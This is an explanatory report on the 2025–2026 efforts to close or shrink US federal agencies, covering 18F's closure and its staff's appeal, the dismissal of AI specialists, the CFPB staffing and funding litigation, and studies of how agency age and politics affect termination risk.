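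18F's record was mixed. Early audits by GSA's inspector general found that 18F had broken federal rules and cost GSA more than it earned in fees. In 2023 the inspector general found that 18F had misled agencies about whether Login.gov, a government sign-in service, met a security standard. Federal News Network reported that 18F had since regained some of its customers' trust. 18F also helped the IRS build Direct File, a free tax-filing service.

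In January 2025 the new administration put Thomas Shedd, who had worked at Tesla for eight years, in charge of the GSA division that included 18F. Willison (2025), in *18f.org*, quotes a staff statement that the division's director had called the team "the gold standard" of civic technology. The praise may well be genuine, but its only source here is the people GSA dismissed.

18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025) gives the staff's account of the next few weeks. On January 31, The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, described 18F as defiantly left-wing. The next day Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), shared the article and wrote "Deleted". In February, 18F staff objected to the closure of a diversity group and to DOGE's demands for access to their computer systems. The office also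 lost its probationary employees that month, and managers moved 16 people to other parts of GSA.

Everyone else received layoff notices around midnight on the night of February 28 to March 1. GSA put them on leave immediately and set their jobs to end 60 days later. A GSA employee told Federal News Network that about 85 people were affected, which matches the number covered by the appeal.

Shedd's email called 18F "non-critical" and said the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA. He cited Trump's February order for large-scale layoffs and a GSA campaign against "non-essential consulting". GSA also planned to cut its total spending by half. Its definition of non-essential consulting covered contracts that produced only things like reports, research or coaching. That definition fit 18F poorly, because the team built working software.

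Lindsay Young, 18F's executive director, gave a different explanation in a post reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. She wrote that 18F had become a target "because we proved that the government can be fixed". According to the appeal, the office's work mostly paid for itself, other agencies wanted far more work than its staff could do, and GSA advertised similar jobs within about 30 days of the layoff notices. If the office did mostly pay for itself, closing it saved GSA very little. Current financial accounts would help settle this, but neither GSA's public explanation nor the appeal includes any.

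Partisan dislike seems the most likely reason for the closure. Musk announced it in response to an article about the staff's politics, four weeks before GSA gave any official reason. The appeal also claims that GSA was retaliating against whistleblowers, but this remains an allegation. 18F was easy to close because it had no statute of its own for a court to enforce. Its age explains very little, since the office was almost 11 years old and everyone covered by the appeal had more than a year of continuous service.

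### What kind of jobs the staff had, and what happened to their appeal

The appeal describes the staff as a mix of term and permanent employees. It omits the authority GSA used to hire them, the length of the terms, and the number of employees in each group, so it is unclear how many would have lost their jobs anyway when their terms expired. But permanent and term staff got the same notice on the same day.

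When the staff asked for the layoff records, GSA's layoff team replied that it had used the rules for closing a whole unit, with "no consideration given to retention standing". This was not quite right, because the rules at the time still required GSA to release people in order of tenure group. The error probably made little practical difference, since everyone was leaving together.

The staff have a better argument about the competitive area, which GSA had limited to 18F. In their appeal, they say this was improper because it kept them from competing for similar jobs elsewhere in the division or in GSA. They also argue that DOGE and the White House, not GSA, had decided on the layoff, and that the closure was a way to remove particular people without the procedures for dismissing them individually. The board's older decisions give that last argument some support, because they bar agencies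 from using a sham reorganization to get rid of people. In one 1984 case, the board rejected an agency's claim that it had too little work, partly because the agency was creating new jobs in the same division.

The staff filed their appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board on May 28, 2025, and asked it to hear the case as a class appeal. The appeal was still pending on March 1, 2026, according to 18F (2026), an anniversary statement by former staff. A class hearing looks unlikely. Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* (2026), by lawyers who represent federal employees, reported that the board had refused to hear layoff cases as class appeals, even when employees raised the same complaints. The lawyers knew of no decision yet on any of the Trump administration's layoffs.

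OPM's takeover of appeals doesn't affect the 18F case, because the new rule covers only layoff notices issued on or after September 2, 2026. But a single administrative judge's ruling may become the board's final decision in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* found that in about 40 percent of employees' appeals against decisions by the board's judges, one of the board's two members stepped aside. That left too few members to rule, so the judge's decision stood.

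### The US Digital Service and the AI Talent Surge

The US Digital Service, a White House technology team, survived but with a different purpose. Musk's team took it over in early 2025, and it became the US DOGE Service. Some of the existing staff lost their jobs. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) mentions these dismissals without giving a number. Some of the people dismissed in February were probably on probation, since *Current Cases*, the law firm Cohen Milstein's list of its lawsuits, includes the Digital Service among the agencies whose fired probationary workers appealed.

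Both teams had employed some of the more than 200 AI specialists whom the Biden administration recruited in about 18 months through its National AI Talent Surge. The recruits worked on projects such as shortening waits for Social Security and helping veterans track their medical care. Several former officials told Bennett that the new administration soon pushed most of the recruits out. Many lost their jobs when DOGE dismissed people on probation or term appointments, and others left when 18F was closed or the Digital Service was taken over.

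Timing alone would have made this group easy to dismiss, since most of those hired into the excepted service would still have been in their trial periods on inauguration day.

The evidence that many of them left is fairly good, because several officials gave similar accounts and the dismissals they described did take place. The evidence for how many left is much weaker, because the only estimate comes from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who said she had helped hire about 250 AI specialists in less than a year and believed that about 10 percent of them remained in April 2025. She had resigned in February, so she could no longer check. The White House and its budget office did not respond to Bennett's questions, and the article cites no official count.

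A loss of 90 percent in three months would also be far above the rate at the eleven large agencies that GAO studied, where about 19 percent of probationary employees left during all of 2025. AI specialists may have fared much worse, especially those in small technology offices that DOGE targeted. But the estimate could also be too high, and it presumably counts people who resigned, as Quirarte did.

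The administration still wanted AI specialists. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience in building and running AI systems. Many of the specialists who lost their jobs apparently did so because their appointments made them easy to remove, whether or not the government needed their skills.

### Fast hiring and weak tenure

Agencies that need technical staff quickly tend to use the excepted service, which has a longer trial period, or term appointments, which give no claim to the job once the term ends. Fast hiring comes with weak protection for a reason. Open competition takes time, but it makes it harder for an administration to give permanent jobs to its friends. If agencies could hire people quickly, without competition, and for life, an outgoing president could fill the government with supporters.

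Terms also let a hostile administration shrink an agency without dismissing anyone, because it can choose not to renew them. Kupor confirms that an agency doesn't have to send a layoff notice when an appointment runs out. If an agency employs everyone on two-year terms, all of those terms will expire within two years of a new president taking office. With four-year terms and steady hiring in earlier years, about half will. The same agency with only permanent staff and ordinary turnover of 8 percent a year would lose about 15 percent of its staff in two years.

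The obvious remedy is to make the jobs permanent, so that staff don't lose them when their terms expire. This would have helped even more under the old layoff rules, which favored permanent staff over term staff.

But permanent jobs have drawbacks. Hiring through open competition is slower, and an agency that hires permanent staff in a hurry may be left with more poor hires and with skills it no longer needs. 18F depended on work from other agencies, so it had reason to want a workforce that could shrink when demand fell. Some technologists may prefer a few years in government to a career there, although others stay longer. Ron Bronson, a former head of design at 18F, worked there for more than seven years.

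An agency can avoid some of the delay by making permanent appointments in the excepted service. This works best if the new employees finish their trial period before a change of president. The agency could also fill urgent jobs with term staff and advertise permanent versions soon afterward. Both approaches commit future budgets to work that may turn out to be temporary.

An agency that saves time by hiring its first 200 specialists on short terms may also find later ones harder to recruit. The government usually pays technical specialists less than private companies do, so job security is one of the few advantages it can offer. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now think twice about working for the government. She is a critic of the administration, but her prediction is plausible.

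GSA abolished every job in 18F, including the permanent ones, so permanent appointments would not have saved the office. Such appointments protect employees when an agency chooses which people to keep or waits for terms to expire.

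## The attempt to empty the CFPB without repealing its law

Unlike 18F, the CFPB had a founding statute and its own source of money. In February 2025, the second Trump administration tried to get rid of the bureau by emptying it without repealing its statute, which makes the CFPB the clearest recent test of that method. A year later, about 70 percent of the staff remained, but the bureau was doing little of its former work.

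### How Congress set the bureau up

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, after the collapse of the mortgage market set off a financial crisis. Several agencies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, but none had it as its main job. The new bureau took over 18 existing consumer laws and enforced a new ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by financial companies.

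Congress also specified many of the bureau's duties. Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia listed them in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). The bureau must run a toll-free number, a website and a database for complaints. It must have offices for fair lending, financial education, military families and older people, and an ombudsman who helps people with private student loans. It must also send Congress regular reports.

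However, the bureau can choose whether to use most of its powers over lenders. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court above Jackson's, emphasized this in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). Congress wrote that the bureau "may" issue rules, conduct investigations and demand documents. It also let the director "fix the number of" employees. A director therefore has to answer complaints about a bank but has wide freedom to decide whether to sue it.

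The director originally served a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president who disliked the bureau would have had to wait for the term to end.

The director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must pay it from its own income, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Congress's appropriations committees cannot review the director's decision.

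The bureau used this money to grow into a large regulator. In its first five years it obtained more than $11 billion in relief for over 25 million consumers. By fiscal year 2025 it had 1,723 authorized permanent posts and a budget of $806.4 million, about two-thirds of it for pay.

### What the Supreme Court changed before 2025

For ten years, the law protected the CFPB's director from removal by the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give that protection to an official who runs an agency alone. The Court struck down the protection but left the rest of the bureau intact. Six years later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it let the president remove members of most commissions too.

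Rohit Chopra, President Biden's choice for director, began his term in 2021 and could have stayed until the autumn of 2026 under the original law. The 2020 ruling allowed Trump to fire him on January 31, 2025, eleven days after taking office.

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding. A trade group for payday lenders had argued that the Constitution requires Congress to fund an agency more directly than it had funded the CFPB. The Court held that a funding law satisfies the Constitution if it names a source of public money and the purposes for which the agency may spend it.

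### February 2025

Trump first made Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, the bureau's acting director. On February 3 Bessent told staff to stop issuing rules, opening investigations and publishing research, unless he approved the work or the law required it. New administrations often order pauses like this.

On February 7, Elon Musk posted "CFPB RIP", and that evening Trump replaced Bessent with Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office. Vought repeated the pause the next day. On February 10 he told employees to "not perform any work tasks" without approval from the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta. This time he did not mention work that the law required. The bureau also closed its headquarters and moved to end the lease.

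Vought also decided on February 8 that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter, because it already had more than $700 million. Congress had given the director sole control over the bureau's funding requests so that hostile politicians couldn't cut off its funding. Once a hostile official ran the bureau, the same rule let him request nothing, and congressional committees couldn't review that decision either.

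The CFPB first dismissed the employees who were easiest to remove, 85 on probation and 130 on fixed terms, including the student loan ombudsman. The probationary employees made up only about 5 percent of the staff, roughly what one would expect at an agency that had stopped growing. Removing most of the others required a layoff, and the bureau planned two that together would have eliminated at least 80 percent of the remaining jobs.

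The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the bureau's staff, had sued on February 9. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, the union claimed that the administration was violating the separation of powers by dismantling an agency Congress had created. Consumer and civil rights groups joined the suit, along with Eva Steege, a pastor with student loans who could not meet the ombudsman after the bureau fired that official. She later died, and her husband took her place in the case.

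Jackson found that the plaintiffs got the court to intervene on the day the bureau was going to dismiss the overwhelming majority of its employees.

### Was it really a shutdown?

The government has always denied that it planned to close the bureau, and some evidence supports the denial. Paoletta began approving legally required work on February 10, starting with the publication of a mortgage rate that lenders need. In the following weeks, managers allowed work on the complaint hotline and a report to Congress. On March 2, Paoletta told everyone they could do whatever the law required without asking first.

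But that message went out on a Sunday afternoon, the day before a hearing Jackson had scheduled. She thought the reversal was probably "a charade for the Court's benefit". By then some required work had lapsed, including maintenance of the complaint database, and the bureau had decided to cancel every contract in five of its divisions. Trump had said he wanted the bureau "totally eliminated".

The city of Baltimore sued separately over the bureau's finances, and Judge Matthew Maddox of Maryland considered some of the same events. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he refused to issue an injunction on March 14 because he thought neither Vought's letter to the Federal Reserve nor the politicians' public statements showed a final decision to defund the bureau. Jackson had more evidence, including the bureau's internal documents and its chief operating officer's testimony at a two-day hearing.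 The bureau had prepared to lay off four-fifths of its staff within weeks, before working out how many people its legal duties required, so it does not appear to have been merely saving money.

### The injunction and the April layoffs

On March 28, 2025, Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to keep things as they are until the court decides the case. She ordered the bureau to:

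- take back the probationary and term employees it had dismissed;
- dismiss nobody else except for cause;
- restore the contracts it had canceled;
- give staff either office space or the means to work from home;
- keep the complaint hotline, website and database running.

The government appealed. On April 11 three appeals judges loosened the order to let the bureau dismiss people if it decided, "after a particularized assessment", that it did not need them to perform its legal duties. Within days the bureau sent layoff notices to 1,483 people, which would have left a staff of roughly 200. It told the court it had made the assessment.

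The judges had presumably expected a smaller cut. On April 28 they withdrew the permission to conduct layoffs, to avoid months of argument over what counts as an assessment and whether a court could review one. The staff kept their jobs, but only narrowly. The episode shows that a general instruction to keep enough people can do little when the officials applying it want the agency to be as small as possible.

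### The appeals court changes its mind

On August 15, 2025, the same court sided with the government, ruling two to one that Jackson should not have issued the injunction. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented.

Katsas considered each group of plaintiffs separately. The unions were suing over lost jobs, and he held that Congress had sent such disputes to the Merit Systems Protection Board and a similar body for labor relations. The government has made the same argument in its appeal over the mass dismissal of probationary employees. The unions argued that the board might not reinstate people in jobs that no longer existed, but Katsas thought it could still provide a meaningful remedy.

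Katsas accepted that people who used the bureau's services could have standing to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, lets people contest an agency's final decisions, but Katsas held that the supposed decision to shut down the bureau did not qualify. He also held that the plaintiffs had no constitutional claim that a court could hear.

The ruling had no immediate effect because the court delayed it to give the losing side time to ask all 11 active judges to rehear the case, as Mondaq's *Trump administration can resume plans to fire more than 1400 CFPB employees* explains. Presidents Obama and Biden had appointed seven of the 11, and a rehearing needed six votes. The full D.C. Circuit granted one on December 17, 2025, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Russell T. Vought* (2025), and threw out the August decision, leaving the ban on layoffs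 in force.

The staff might well have lost their jobs that autumn if the case had come before a court with different judges. Trump had appointed both judges in the August majority. Different judges read the same text of the Dodd-Frank Act in August and December.

### The plan to keep 556 people

The full court heard arguments on February 24, 2026. One judge asked whether the bureau could share its current plans for layoffs, and on March 31 the government produced one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) asked for permission to carry it out. The plan would have cut the staff from 1,174 to 556, as follows:

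| Division | On staff, March 2026 | To keep | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 350 | 77 | 78% |
| Operations | 255 | 133 | 48% |
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 142 | 125 | 12% |
| Enforcement | 137 | 50 | 64% |
| Consumer response and education | 127 | 90 | 29% |
| Director's office | 62 | 15 | 76% |
| Legal | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| External affairs and other programs | 41 | 6 | 85% |
| Total | 1,174 | 556 | 53% |

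The plan was far more careful than anything the bureau had produced in April 2025. For each division, it listed the legal duties and explained why the remaining staff could perform them. Of the 90 people in consumer response and education, for example, 81 would handle complaints. According to the plan, software already routed most complaints to the company concerned and sent back the answer, outside contractors could take on more of the work, and better screening would remove fake and duplicate complaints. But the plan also reported growing demand from congressional offices and a record number of requests for information, so the remaining staff may have had less spare capacity than it claimed.

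The plan also showed how much an agency can lose while still meeting its listed duties. The division that takes complaints, as Congress requires, would have lost 29 percent of its staff, while enforcement, which is optional, would have lost 64 percent. Supervision, which sends examiners into banks and other lenders, would have lost 78 percent, although the law requires some of it. The deputy director would also have served as the student loan ombudsman, which satisfies the requirement to have one but would probably leave little time for borrowers.

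The bureau told a court in April 2025 that it could perform its duties with about 200 people. Less than a year later it chose to keep 556, so the earlier assessment does not look serious. The bureau was careful not to say that the earlier plan would have broken the law. In its memo, it attributed the new number to the leadership's "discretionary priorities" and said that the complaint staff included some cushion.

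### The case is put on hold

On June 19, 2026, the full appeals court refused to let the bureau go ahead with its plan. It sent the plan to Jackson to decide whether the new circumstances justified changing her injunction, and rejected the government's request to give her a 45-day deadline. The court left open the main question of how far a president can shrink the bureau without Congress (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

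Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term, to run it permanently. On July 9, both sides asked Jackson to wait so that Johnson could decide whether he wanted the layoffs at all, and she agreed the next day. According to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026), the pause lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms him or until January 3, 2027, whichever comes first, and the injunction remains in force in the meantime. Jackson can extend the pause if the bureau still has no confirmed director in January.

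Johnson has been more cautious than the people who chose him. At his hearing on July 23, he called the bureau "a creature of statute" and said he did not intend to eliminate it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB* (2026). He wanted Congress to change the law but did not say how. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026) reported that he promised only an "open mind" on staffing.

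Paoletta, who had handled the stop-work order, became acting director on August 1, according to the CFPB's *Mark Paoletta, Acting Director* (2026). On September 17 the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11, along party lines, to send Johnson's nomination to the full Senate. Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry and that the White House had nominated him only after trying to destroy the bureau, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

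### The fight over money

While the staffing case was going on, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law of July 2025. The new cap for fiscal year 2026 was $466.8 million, compared with about $862 million at the old rate.

A single section of a much longer law cut the bureau's income almost in half. Nobody seriously disputes that Congress may do this, and voters can hold its members responsible.

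The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve had no money to give the bureau. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the bureau's funds come from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. A Justice Department opinion of November 7, 2025, described in Mondaq's *Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach to head CFPB*, took "earnings" to mean profit. The Federal Reserve had been running at a loss since 2022 because it was paying more in interest than it received, so on this reading the bureau had nothing to draw on. The administration told the court that the bureau would run out of money in early 2026, and Vought said publicly that he expected it to close within two or three months.

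"Earnings" can mean everything that comes in, and that reading fits the law much better than the Justice Department's, though people do often use the word as the department does, to mean what is left after costs. Congress wanted the bureau to have a steady income whatever the politics of the day. On the Justice Department's reading, the bureau would lose all its funding whenever interest rates rose far enough to push the Federal Reserve into loss. The Federal Reserve had also kept paying the bureau for years while losing money.

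Jackson rejected the Justice Department's reading on December 30, 2025. She held that the government could not use it as a reason to let the bureau's money run out, because that would bring about the shutdown she had forbidden. The bureau soon began planning for the payments to continue. In its March 2026 plan, it expected to need about $268.6 million from the Federal Reserve over the rest of the fiscal year without layoffs, or $181.1 million with them.

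By then the government was arguing that obeying the injunction cost $677.5 million a year, far above the new cap, and that the bureau was covering the difference from its reserves. By this account, some layoffs would be unavoidable by the last quarter of 2026. This argument was much stronger than the one about earnings because Congress had set the cap.

It lasted about three months. In July the bureau's chief financial officer declared that it could afford its current staff indefinitely if its spending grew no faster than a standard index of labor costs. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the officer credited operational savings and voluntary departures. Both savings may well be real. But this was the third forecast in about eight months, and each one suited what the administration wanted from the court at the time: first to close the bureau, then to lay people off, and finally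 to wait for Johnson. Courts have good reason to ask for the underlying accounts when an agency's leaders predict that it will soon run out of money.

### May a president shrink an agency until it stops working?

The government's best argument starts from the text of the law. Congress let the director decide how many people the bureau employs and made most of its powers optional. It could have required a minimum number of examiners or inspections, but it didn't. A president who campaigned on lighter regulation can therefore choose a director who regulates lightly, and a smaller staff is a normal result of that choice. Otherwise, the argument goes, a judge runs the bureau. By March 2026, Jackson's order had for a year prevented the acting director from setting the size of his staff, and the Justice Department complained that she had made the previous administration's choices binding on the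 current one.

On this view, the law also offers enough protection without a sweeping injunction. Employees can challenge their dismissals before the bodies Congress created to hear such cases. If the bureau doesn't answer someone's complaint, that person can sue, and a judge can order the bureau to answer without restoring every contract and job.

Congress decided that the bureau must exist, and the plaintiffs argue that the president can ask Congress to repeal that decision but cannot repeal it alone, just as President Nixon could not close the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973. A director may lawfully dismiss one employee, cancel one contract or skip one request for money, but the plaintiffs argue that officials who take all of these steps at once in order to close the agency have closed it without Congress.

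They also make a practical point about timing, probably the hardest for the government to answer. If a court waits until the bureau has failed to perform a particular duty, there may be nobody left to carry out its order. The examiners will have found other jobs, the contracts will have lapsed and the data may be gone. Jackson gave this as her main reason for acting early, and a government witness had warned that the harm would be irreparable.

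Each side is partly right about the law, which lets a director shrink the bureau but not shrink it to nothing. The dispute is over how far the director may cut and who decides. The April 2025 plan cut too far by any sensible standard. The March 2026 plan is a much harder case, because a bureau with 556 people could probably answer its phones, publish its reports and bring a few lawsuits. If a future court allows that plan, it will be because Congress listed the bureau's services in detail but left its policing of lenders largely to the director.

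### Which protections bought time

The bureau's list of legal duties did the most to hold off the layoffs. It gave Jackson a concrete standard, and it gave the case plaintiffs who had lost something specific, such as a meeting with the ombudsman or data from the complaint database. Those plaintiffs were important because the unions' claims may still fail on jurisdiction. 18F also had customers, but no law entitled them to its help. If the pause runs until January 3, 2027, the injunction will have held off mass layoffs for 21 months.

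Independent funding also helped, though less obviously. The bureau's reserves paid for staff it could no longer have afforded under the new cap, and it did not depend on an annual spending bill from which Congress could quietly omit it. But independent funding did not protect the bureau from its own director, and a court order was needed to keep the money coming.

If the rule against removing the director had survived, it might have protected the bureau more than either. Chopra would not have ordered his own staff to stop work. An opponent could still have cut the bureau's funding through Congress, as happened in July 2025, but would have had to wait until late 2026 to take control of it by replacing him.

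### What the bureau lost anyway

Employees could still leave the bureau while an injunction blocked it from dismissing them. It had 1,174 employees in March 2026, 32 percent below the 1,723 posts authorized a year earlier, but some of those posts were vacant, so that figure overstates the loss. The layoff of 1,483 people would have removed about 90 percent of the staff, which implies that the bureau had around 1,650 employees in early 2025 and had since lost nearly 30 percent of them. GAO's eleven large agencies lost about 15 percent in 2025. The bureau's staff has probably shrunk further since March. In June Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Capital One’s Brian Johnson to Lead Hobbled CFPB* (2026) described hundreds of departures, and the administration was still pressing to lay off about half of the remaining employees.

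Enforcement was 46 percent below its authorized size, the largest gap, while consumer response and education was 16 percent below. The difference may partly reflect older vacancies. Investigators also had reason to leave first, since they had the least to do and lenders' law firms could use their skills.

More employees may leave even without layoffs. The bureau planned to close its regional offices and order staff back to in-person work, which for many would mean moving to Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor called this a backhanded reduction in force. The July pause does not cover the plan, so the union would have to challenge it separately.

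The bureau's work shrank more than its staff did. AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity aimed at undoing its earlier work. The injunction could make the bureau keep its investigators, but no court had ordered it to assign them any investigations. Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026) reported that Vought told Congress in July 2026 that he had found a "weaponized" agency and defended the cuts. Some of his supporters would count fewer investigations as a success.

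The bureau's age does little to explain the attempt to empty it, since it was more than 13 years old when Vought arrived and few of its employees were new. The administration strongly disliked both the CFPB and 18F, but the CFPB had a far stronger legal basis, which is probably why it was still open in September 2026, a year and a half after 18F closed.

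## Are young agencies cut more often than old ones?

The CFPB was 13 years old when the Trump administration tried to empty it, and 18F was almost 11 when it closed. Two cases can't show whether young agencies are generally at greater risk, but political scientists have studied records of hundreds of agencies. Among US agencies founded after the Second World War, the risk of closure seems to have peaked between the second and fifth years. Lacking a statute, or working under a president from the other party, mattered about as much as age. For the 2025 cuts, the clearest predictor so far is how liberal an agency seemed, but the studies that found this did not test age.

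### How a hazard can fall without anyone getting safer

The termination hazard is the chance that an agency of a given age will end within the next year. Researchers calculate it by dividing the number of agencies that ended at that age by the number that reached it. If 71 of 100 agencies reach their fourth year and 5 of those 71 end during it, the hazard for that year is 5 out of 71, or about 7 percent.

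The hazard can fall with age even if individual agencies don't become safer as they gain experience and allies. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies on the same day. Twenty are weak, perhaps because they have no statute, and each year half of the remaining weak agencies close. The other 80 are strong, and each year 5 percent of the remaining strong agencies close. The table gives the results, rounded to whole agencies.

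| Year of life | Weak agencies at start | Strong agencies at start | All agencies at start | Ended during the year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 2 | 10 | 76 | 86 | 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 72 | 77 | 6 | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 69 | 71 | 5 | 7% |
| 5 | 1 | 65 | 66 | 4 | 6% |

The overall hazard drops by more than half, even though the risk stays at 50 percent a year for each weak agency and 5 percent for each strong one. The weak agencies end sooner, so by the fifth year nearly all the survivors are strong. A researcher who couldn't tell the two types apart might conclude that being young puts an agency at risk. That conclusion would mislead the founders of a strong agency, which is as safe in its first year as in its fifth.

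To find the effect of age itself, researchers have to compare young and old agencies that are otherwise alike. They can match agencies on traits they can measure, such as whether an agency has a statute, but it is much harder to match them on traits like competence or popularity.

### Fifty years of American agencies

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), an early attempt to count how many agencies end, compared the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and concluded that they were very durable. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, summarizes the result as 27 endings among 421 agencies but considers it misleading, because an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would not appear in either year. Kaufman's method therefore left out many of the agencies that died young, which makes it a poor guide to the risks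 young agencies face.

Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, to list agencies that started between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory bodies, research institutions and a few other types. Of the 426 agencies on his list, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is about 59 percent, although the paper reports 62 percent.

Lewis estimated that a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began raised the hazard by about 67 percent. The hazard was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House. It was highest for an agency that started when one party controlled both and later faced the other party in control of both. He estimated that this change more than tripled the hazard and made the agency about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

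These results don't answer the question about age because Lewis used a Cox model, a statistical method that lets the hazard vary with age in any way but doesn't estimate how. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to estimate this. They dropped the agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary and made some corrections, which left 398 agencies. Of these, 227 ended over a combined 6,299 years of agency life, an average hazard of 3.6 percent a year.

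Carpenter and Lewis tested competing predictions. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that agencies build stronger ties over time with the people they serve. If he was right, the hazard should be highest at the start and then fall steadily. Other theorists held that founders protect a new agency well but that the coalition behind it gradually breaks up, which would make the hazard rise with age.

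Carpenter and Lewis theorized that an agency's hazard of being closed starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or follow orders, and learns only from occasional failures and scandals. The politician compares the running count of these with the number an average agency would have had by then. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so the politician waits until the excess passes a threshold. This threshold is higher than the expense of closure alone would justify, because waiting also helps show whether the early failures were just bad luck.

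In this model, hardly any agency fails often enough to reach the threshold in its first months. The worst ones reach it over the next few years. After that, most of the survivors are agencies that seldom fail, and some will never reach it. The hazard later falls because agencies differ in quality and the worst are removed first, which is the same kind of sorting as in the table above.

The data fit this theory better than the others, though not perfectly. In the simplest calculation, an agency's risk of ending rose to a peak at about five years and then fell unevenly. Carpenter and Lewis also estimated a separate risk for each of the first 20 years, adjusting for politics, the economy and how each agency was created. The highest early estimates were for years two and five. Calculated from their published coefficients, the odds of ending in year five were about twice those in year one and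 2.4 times those in year ten. An agency in its first year faced about the same risk as one more than 20 years old.

The fall in the risk of being cut after year five is better established than the rise before it. The difference between the first and fifth years is barely statistically significant, even by a lenient test. The estimates for years 18 and 19 are about as high as the one for year five, although fewer agencies survived that long. The main evidence for an early rise comes from models that assume the risk follows a simple curve, and Carpenter and Lewis note that these models tended to overestimate the early risk and underestimate the later risk.

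An agency's legal origin mattered at least as much as its age. In the same study, agencies created by statute had about a third of the hazard of agencies created by executive order, and those created by a department head had about two-thirds. On these estimates, a five-year-old agency created by statute was slightly safer than a ten-year-old one created by executive order. The hazard was also about 60 percent higher under a president from the other party, and about twice as high under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones.

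A new agency usually spends its first years under the president who wanted it, but how long this lasts depends on when it was founded. An agency founded early in a presidency has at least three years before a hostile successor can arrive, while one founded in the final autumn may have only weeks. Carpenter and Lewis adjusted for changes of party and still found that the risk of termination peaked early. But the founders of a new agency would probably learn more from the date of the next change of president than from the average risk at each age.

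### What the studies count as an ending

Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency to a new department. This definition treats some very different events as the same. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. The U.S. Geological Survey, which dates from 1879, survived. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, while most of the people and work of the National Biological Service moved to the Geological Survey. Both the Bureau and the Service ended by Lewis's definition, although many of the biologists kept doing the same work.

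Some of the early deaths in the data may therefore be reorganizations that did little harm. Lewis answers that structure affects policy, because an agency's place in the government determines who can influence it. That is a good reason to study reorganizations, but a government can reorganize an agency without intending to weaken it. For example, Lewis found that the hazard of agency death was about two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime, because presidents move offices around to prepare for war.

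The definition also misses most cases in which an agency loses much of its staff or budget but stays formally open. The CFPB would have counted as alive in April 2025 even if it had carried out its plan to keep only about 200 people. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote that a government can effectively kill an agency by cutting its budget. They excluded such cases partly because they considered them rare and partly because formal closure often followed. That assumption was probably reasonable for the period up to 1997 but would be a poor one for 2025.

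Another gap is that Lewis left out offices too small to appear in the *Manual*. Teams like 18F, which a department can create and close with a memo, may well be the most fragile, so the published hazards could be too low for them.

Studies of programs, the specific activities agencies spend money on, can catch some of these hidden cuts, because a program can end while its agency stays open. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed 2,059 federal programs that started between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the study found that cuts and eliminations were common and rose when control of Congress changed parties. Eliminations jumped in Reagan's first year and again after the Republican victory of the 1990s. When the parties that had held the majority lost an average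 of 10 percent of their seats, program spending fell by about 4 percent. This supports Lewis's conclusion about political turnover with a measure that doesn't depend on what happens to an agency's name.

### British agencies

Research on Britain gives less support to the idea that politicians wait for evidence of failure. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies, the semi-separate units that run services for government departments, from 1989 to 2012. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to end than those that met them, and their replacements performed no better. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention.

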